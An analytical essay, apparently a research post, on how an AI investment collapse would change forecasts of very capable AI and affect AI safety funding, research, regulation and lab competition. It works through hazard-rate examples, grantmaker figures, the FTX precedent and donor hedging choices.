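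*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of taking it as given. Economic growth raises AI investment, which buys compute, which automates more work and raises growth again. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In another version of the result, it would be best to invest $25 trillion immediately. Epoch AI itself calls this prediction dubious, because real investors do not know what they will earn. That uncertainty also makes a collapse possible, so a model in which such a large investment is best is a poor guide to the risk of one.

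Some writers argue that very capable AI must arrive this decade or progress will slow. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if funding stops keeping pace around 2029, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until around 2050. The essay also has natural text running out around 2029. It describes a plateau in funding rather than a fall, but a plateau can lower a forecast more than the risk of a collapse does. If the milestone's hazard is 20% a year for three years and 7.6% a year after that, with no collapse, the chance of reaching it within ten years is 71%. With the 13% collapse hazard and no plateau, the chance was 78%. Adding the collapse hazard to the plateau lowers the chance only from 71% to 69%, because a collapse would then just bring the slowdown forward.

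*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has the easiest published model to adapt. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a forecast of time horizons. A reader can enter a 30% fall in 2028 and see the resulting forecast, though it depends on the model's assumption that AI researchers can't replace compute.

Forecasters who left out a collapse have done well recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a good reason not to lengthen the baseline forecast out of general caution. But investment was rising throughout those 18 months, so the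 scores don't show how well anyone would forecast progress during a slump.

### Common errors

People often count the risk of a collapse twice. In the August update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project lowered his model's chance of an "automated coder" (AI that can replace a company's human programmers) from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He was allowing for several weaknesses in the model and for "unknown unknowns", which might well include a loss of funding. He also said he had become more optimistic about AI capital spending since the group set its compute figures in December, so the adjustment was probably not mainly about funding.

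Halstead's numbers imply a hazard of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year after that. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a milestone that AI has not reached by 2030 is probably harder than it looked. But if a forecaster has already lowered the later rates to allow for scarce funding, applying the full collapse adjustment would count that effect twice. It is safer to start with a forecast that explicitly assumes continued funding and then adjust for a collapse once.

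A second error is to treat a crash in share prices as the end of progress. If a forecaster uses the 45% chance of a crash within two years, which is about 26% a year, and assumes that a crash makes the milestone impossible, the chance of reaching it within ten years comes out at 49%, but the proper calculation gives 78%.

The milestone can also come before the collapse. With a 20% baseline, the collapse comes first only about a third of the time. Someone who assumes it always does, which is easy to do after reading about railways and telecoms, is in effect using the post-collapse hazard of 7.6% from the first day. That gives a 33% chance of reaching the milestone within five years instead of 60%. The assumption is closer to the truth with a 5% baseline, but even then the milestone comes first in 29% of futures.

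## What a funding collapse would do to AI safety work

A funding collapse would probably delay very capable AI, but the delay would make AI safer only if people used the extra time well. AI safety work includes research into controlling AI systems and preventing their misuse, and policy work aimed at turning that research into rules. Much of its funding comes from the same industry that would have lost its own.

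### Where the money comes from

AI labs, private donors and governments pay for safety work. The labs' share is the hardest to measure because the labs don't publish comparable figures. The 5% of compute that Gan's model assigns to safety research would be about $2 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending.

That would be roughly as much as all the main grantmakers combined are expected to give in 2026. Their expected giving is about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025, according to figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Both totals are rough because some grantmakers fund each other and the 2025 figures leave out two grantmakers.

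| Grantmaker | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Over a dozen donors, excluding the major AI companies and their staff |
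| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

More than half of the total therefore depends on one couple, although Coefficient's figure also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. An organisation can have many funders and still depend on one industry. The research group FAR.AI names five main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Three are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fourth is a fund backed by the AI labs' industry body. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one changes its mind, but less so if technology shares crash.

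Anthropic's IPO could make the dependence much greater. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, all in Anthropic shares. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and the company will match each share they give with up to three more. TechCrunch valued all this at $156 billion when the shares traded at $95. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

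At the early December price of about $121, the $156 billion would be worth about $199 billion. If the shares then fell 78%, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, about $44 billion would be left. That is still over 20 times what the grantmakers expect to give this year, although much of it will go to other causes and donors may spread it over decades. Safety organisations could therefore be better funded after a crash than they are now, but only if Anthropic's donors choose to support them.

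Most of the donors can't protect this money yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the co-founders may have to wait until November. If the shares crash before then, the donations will shrink too.

Some safety organisations would lose little because they refuse donations from AI companies and their executives. METR is one, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The article also predicts that little Anthropic money will reach groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, so these critics of the labs would lose little directly if Anthropic's shares fell.

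Government money depends less on share prices, but there isn't much of it. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, funded partly by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An American program offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. A deep recession could shrink these budgets too.

### The precedent of FTX

Safety organisations have lost a major funder before. The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, nine months after its founder's charity launched the Future Fund. FTX and its associates had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which left about $30 million for the others.

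The loss of expected money was much larger. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) puts it at several hundred million dollars a year across all causes supported by effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. People had left jobs and started projects because they expected this money to continue.

The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, invited applications from grantees who had never received their money and from those who wanted to set theirs aside for FTX's creditors. It also briefly paused most new commitments on AI risk and related causes while it worked out what it could afford. It later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers.

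Grants became harder to get after the pause. Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 55% of its previous 18 months' grants in these areas, by value, would have met its new standard. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, estimated that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed its own new standard. By July 2023, the fund had under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, according to its *April 2023* (2023) report.

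Open Philanthropy's capital also shrank in 2022, partly because Meta's shares fell, so two apparently separate funders lost money in the same year. Benjamin Todd warns in *AI stocks could crash* that this could happen again, because if AI shares fell, other shares and speculative investments would probably fall at the same time.

Other donors made up part of the loss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30–42 million in 2023. Five new grantmakers also started, with less than $10 million between them. One estimate was that the main EA funders would spend 30% less on AI safety in 2023, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* considers this too pessimistic about Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had budgeted its capital to last at least 20 years, so it could keep spending after a bad year, unlike FTX's charity, which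 depended on a business that could fail in a week.

A crash in AI shares would be less damaging than FTX's failure in one way. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that nobody could reclaim donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, whereas FTX's creditors could demand grants back. But new donors would probably be harder to find. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after FTX failed, and the public interest it created brought new money into AI safety, whereas an AI crash would more likely put donors off.

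### Hedging in both directions

A donor who fears a crash can sell technology shares and buy safer assets, such as government bonds, to keep making grants when other donors stop. *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) advises people whose wealth is in one AI company to reduce that risk and take more risk in the projects they fund. It notes that chip and AI hardware shares lost over $1 trillion in July.

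Mission hedging means that a donor who worries about AI buys AI shares, because they should rise most if AI advances quickly, when safety work is most urgent. If AI stalls, the donor has less money but also less need for it.

The right choice depends on when safety money does the most good. Suppose that AI shares are equally likely to double or to lose 60%, that cash keeps its value, and that every doubling of a donor's budget does the same amount of good. Let f be the fraction of the money in AI shares, and let v be how much more safety work matters if the shares double than if they fall. The donor should choose the f that makes this as large as possible:

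v × ln(1 + f) + ln(1 − 0.6f)

If safety work matters equally in both cases (v = 1), a third of the money should be in AI shares. If it matters twice as much when the shares double, the fraction rises to 78%. If it matters half as much, the donor should hold no AI shares.

People disagree about whether v is above or below 1. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are most needed if AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in that case too. It also gives a counterargument that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI is less powerful than people expected, which would make safety less urgent. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* says it is unclear whether extra safety money would be worth more or less if Anthropic succeeds, and leaves this effect out of its investment decisions.

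Share prices are only weakly linked to AI progress, which is a reason to keep v close to 1. The largest technology shares lost almost half their value in 2022, just before a period of very rapid progress, so a donor relying on them as a hedge would have been short of money when the hedge was needed. In this example, v would have to be at least 3 to justify keeping everything in AI shares. Keeping everything in Anthropic is riskier still, because one company can fail while its competitors thrive.

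Giving the money away now is a third option. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues that saved money will arrive too late if AI goes badly and will be unnecessary if it goes well. It also objects that investing in AI companies speeds up AI development. A donor who buys new shares from a company does speed it up, but one who buys shares from another investor does so much less.

A safety donor who owns AI shares also has a conflict of interest, because rules that slow the companies down would make the donor poorer. Coefficient deals with this by giving away its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. By default, the stakes go to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund.

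### Safety teams, laid-off engineers and cheap chips

A lab that ran short of cash would probably protect the safety work its products depend on. Customers want models that don't leak their data, and a lab that stopped blocking dangerous requests would soon be in legal trouble. Research into controlling much more capable future systems earns nothing for years, so it would be easier to cut.

Labs and technology companies have cut safety teams even when AI money was plentiful. Microsoft closed its AI ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, while it was investing billions in OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI broke up its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI. So a team's survival depends on the priorities of the lab's leaders as well as on money.

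In a milder slump, safety researchers' resources might keep growing, but more slowly. If a lab's compute grew 1.4-fold a year and safety research kept its 5% share, safety researchers would have almost three times as much compute after three years. They would lose compute only if the lab cut their share faster than its total compute grew.

Layoffs would make it easier for safety organisations to hire engineers, but only if the organisations could pay them. A nonprofit whose budget fell 40% while salaries fell 20% could employ a quarter fewer people. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety careers, offers career changers grants of up to $200,000 and expects to give out about $11 million in 2026, enough to support about 55 people at the maximum grant. After FTX's failure, one new grantmaker received about 600 applications and could fund few of them, so a shortage of applicants wasn't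 limiting the field.

Cheaper compute would help outside safety researchers with some kinds of work. They could use old chips to study freely available models, test ways of monitoring them and repeat other people's experiments. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University tells the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would not let newcomers challenge the technology giants, who can afford the latest hardware, but safety researchers don't need to compete with those companies. Cheap chips would not give them access to the labs' newest unreleased models, which is often what they lack.

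The same chips would also be available to people trying to make AI more capable. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, worries that after a crash researchers would no longer face pressure to release chatbots and would use cheap compute to invent more efficient designs. Researchers similarly kept working on neural networks after the boom in expert systems ended.

### Would a collapse make regulation easier?

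Ellen nevertheless thinks a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), he argues that executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be furious about the waste. Many groups already have complaints about AI, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes. Ellen wants an alliance of such groups to be ready before the crash.

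He doesn't expect the AI safety community to lead it, because he considers its members too close to the labs and too inexperienced at building alliances with people who see the world differently. He also expects the public to ridicule anyone who talks about the dangers of powerful AI just after the industry has failed to deliver it.

Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* against hoping for a crash, mainly because lawmakers would lose trust in experts on advanced AI. Those experts earned that trust by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people thought. A crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if AI kept improving. Rules against catastrophic risks would lose the most support, because they make sense only to people who expect AI to become very powerful.

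Leicht expects politicians to replace those rules with populist attacks on the technology industry. Ellen sees the same public anger as an opportunity to regulate AI. They largely agree about the public mood after a crash but disagree about whether laws passed in that mood would reduce the most serious risks. Limits on computing power, one of the measures Ellen favours, might reduce those risks regardless of why people support the limits. Copyright rules or protections for workers would reduce them only indirectly, by making AI more expensive to develop.

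Past crashes mostly led to financial laws. After 1929 the US Congress regulated share sales and separated ordinary banks from investment banks. It tightened accounting rules in 2002, after the dot-com crash and several corporate frauds, and regulated banks more strictly in 2010. Radio and the internet were central to two of these booms, but the laws did not make either technology safer. After an AI crash, it would therefore probably be easier to regulate AI companies' debts and accounts than to require tests for dangerous abilities.

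Ellen's window might also open at the wrong time. The public would notice a crash in share prices at once, since 62% of Americans own shares, according to a Gallup survey cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But in the railway and telecom busts, investment took two to four years to fall by 30%. The labs could therefore still have plenty of money for lobbying when public anger peaked, and by the time they were weak, news coverage might have shifted to other topics.

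A collapse would also reduce the money available to campaigners for regulation. According to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. If AI companies cut their political spending, campaigners both for and against regulation would have less money.

Leicht advises experts whose predictions look wrong after a crash to keep quiet for a while and return when interest revives. This might protect their reputations, but it would leave the debate to others while Congress was writing new laws. Experts who had always said that share prices and AI progress can move separately would have less reason to keep quiet.

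Opposition to AI can also grow before a crash. Texas and Georgia elected governors opposed to new data centers while AI investment was still growing quickly. An alliance for regulation could start now from local disputes like these.

### Rescues by the state

The American government could respond to a crash by supporting the whole financial system, helping particular AI companies or buying what they have built. Odlyzko, the historian of railway manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably pour cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. He thinks this would increase the national debt and inequality, and could lead to "true populist movements". The extra cash might also make it easier for AI companies to borrow again, which would shorten the slump and the delay to capable AI.

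The government is less able to mount a rescue than it once was. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, cites its record debt, a weaker dollar and political pressure on the Federal Reserve.

The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* (2026) describes a proposal by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School that federally funded research centers buy the data centers of bankrupt firms and offer cloud computing as a public service. He prefers this to saving the companies. He would also replace some lost corporate research money with government money and create a new agency to regulate digital markets.

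Public data centers could be very useful for safety research, because universities could run experiments they can't afford today. But the data centers could also support work that makes AI more capable, and Ramzanali's stated aim is to preserve the technology. The effect on safety would depend largely on who decided which projects got the compute.

He also wants Congress to make companies choose between developing AI and owning the data centers that run it. This would end many of the circular deals between labs and cloud companies. It would also leave Google's AI researchers without the profits of its cloud business, making them more dependent on outside investors. The rule might prevent one funding collapse but make AI development more vulnerable to later ones.

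A government that rescued a lab could attach safety conditions, such as requiring the lab to let outsiders test its models before release. When the American government rescued General Motors in 2009, it made the company replace its chief executive. But a government that had lent a lab billions of dollars would also have a reason to avoid rules that reduced the lab's profits.

### Fewer labs and foreign rivals

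A collapse would probably leave fewer leading labs. People who replied to Ellen's post expected Google to survive on its existing wealth and thought Microsoft might absorb OpenAI if OpenAI failed. Fewer labs would be easier for regulators to watch and would find it easier to reach agreements with each other. But the labs with the most cash would survive, and they are not necessarily the most careful. A buyer could also drop the safety policies of the lab it bought.

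A funding collapse could make competition between AI labs more dangerous. A lab with six months of cash left has a strong reason to release its next model early, even if its safety team wants another month of tests. Once that lab fails or is bought, the pressure on the others might ease. The riskiest period could be the start of a collapse, when several labs are still trying to survive.

Chinese companies might keep spending. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed to an AI crash because its policy focuses on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. She still expects some damage on both sides.

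Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind the leading American lab. If the American lab slowed to 38% of its old pace and the Chinese lab kept its own, the Chinese lab would catch up in about ten months. It would probably take longer, since some of the Chinese lab's progress comes from copying American work, which would also slow down. But even a partial catch-up could lead American politicians to oppose safety rules and spend public money on the labs. An agreement would be a much better basis for an international slowdown than a collapse caused by Western investors, because in a collapse China would not have promised anything in return.

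### What a delay is worth if safety work slows too

A delay lets safety researchers finish more work before very capable AI arrives, but only if their work slows less than AI progress does. In the earlier example, a collapse halfway to a milestone four years away cuts AI progress to 38% of its old pace, so what would have been the last two years of progress takes 5.3 years. If safety researchers kept working at half their old pace, they would complete the equivalent of 4.6 years of work before the milestone, compared with 4 if there had been no collapse. If their pace fell to 30%, they would complete only 3.6.

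That calculation assumes that safety work would otherwise have continued at a steady pace, but its funding has been growing very quickly. If safety work would have grown 50% a year without a collapse, then to break even, it would have to continue after the collapse at a constant pace of at least 71% of its level just before. A collapse that ended the growth in safety funding could therefore do more harm than the delay does good.

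More money doesn't always produce proportionally more research, though. Some problems need one good idea followed by years of checking, and for those, extra time helps more than extra staff does. Lawmakers and standards bodies also work slowly, and their pace depends little on AI investment. A delay in AI progress would give them more time even if research grants fell sharply.

Some safety work can't start early, because researchers need a very capable model, or something close to it, to test how such a model behaves. A funding slump would help this work if it gave researchers more time with each new generation of models. It would help less if AI progress paused and then sped up when investors came back, because researchers would get a few extra years with weaker systems but little extra time with the dangerous ones.

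### Decisions that do and don't depend on the odds

Some precautions make sense whether the chance of a collapse is 10% or 35%. A safety organisation shouldn't rely on pledged shares it hasn't received to hire permanent staff. It should keep more than one month of spending in reserve, which is all the Long-Term Future Fund had left in 2023. It should also ask its largest donors for written multi-year commitments. Coefficient has already made some, including a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot. Organisations should also find out what their donors' wealth is invested in, because five donors who own the same shares could all cut their giving in the same month.

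For most Anthropic employees who plan to give, it makes sense to sell or donate some shares when they first can. They would still benefit from the shares they keep if the price rose, and their charities would be protected from the worst losses. People who work on policy can keep their credibility by basing their case on what AI systems can already do rather than on how much investors are spending. They can also draft laws in advance, since Congress may act quickly after a crash or after an accident unrelated to investment.

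How much money to hold back does depend on the probability. Suppose that money saved for two years loses a fifth of its value to the cause if there is no collapse, because it arrives later. If p is the chance of a collapse and k is how many times more useful a dollar would be after one, saving is better than giving now when

p × k + (1 − p) × 0.8 > 1

If the chance of a collapse is 25%, a dollar would have to be at least 1.6 times as useful afterwards as it is now to justify holding it in reserve. That threshold rises to 2.8 times if the chance is 10%, and falls to about 1.4 times if it is 35%. FTX's failure shows that good projects can go unfunded after a shock, but nobody has measured how much more useful a dollar becomes. A donor who thinks a collapse is unlikely should give most of the money now, while one who puts the chance near 35% has a good case for a larger reserve.

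The same is true of a campaign designed for the aftermath of a crash. Ellen's organisers would spend years preparing for an event that may never happen, or may come after the most important decisions about AI have been made. Building alliances with unions, privacy groups and people who live near data centers is safer, because those alliances could also influence laws during a boom. Waiting for cheaper compute is also a bet on a collapse, so researchers who expect very capable AI in 2027 should start their experiments now.
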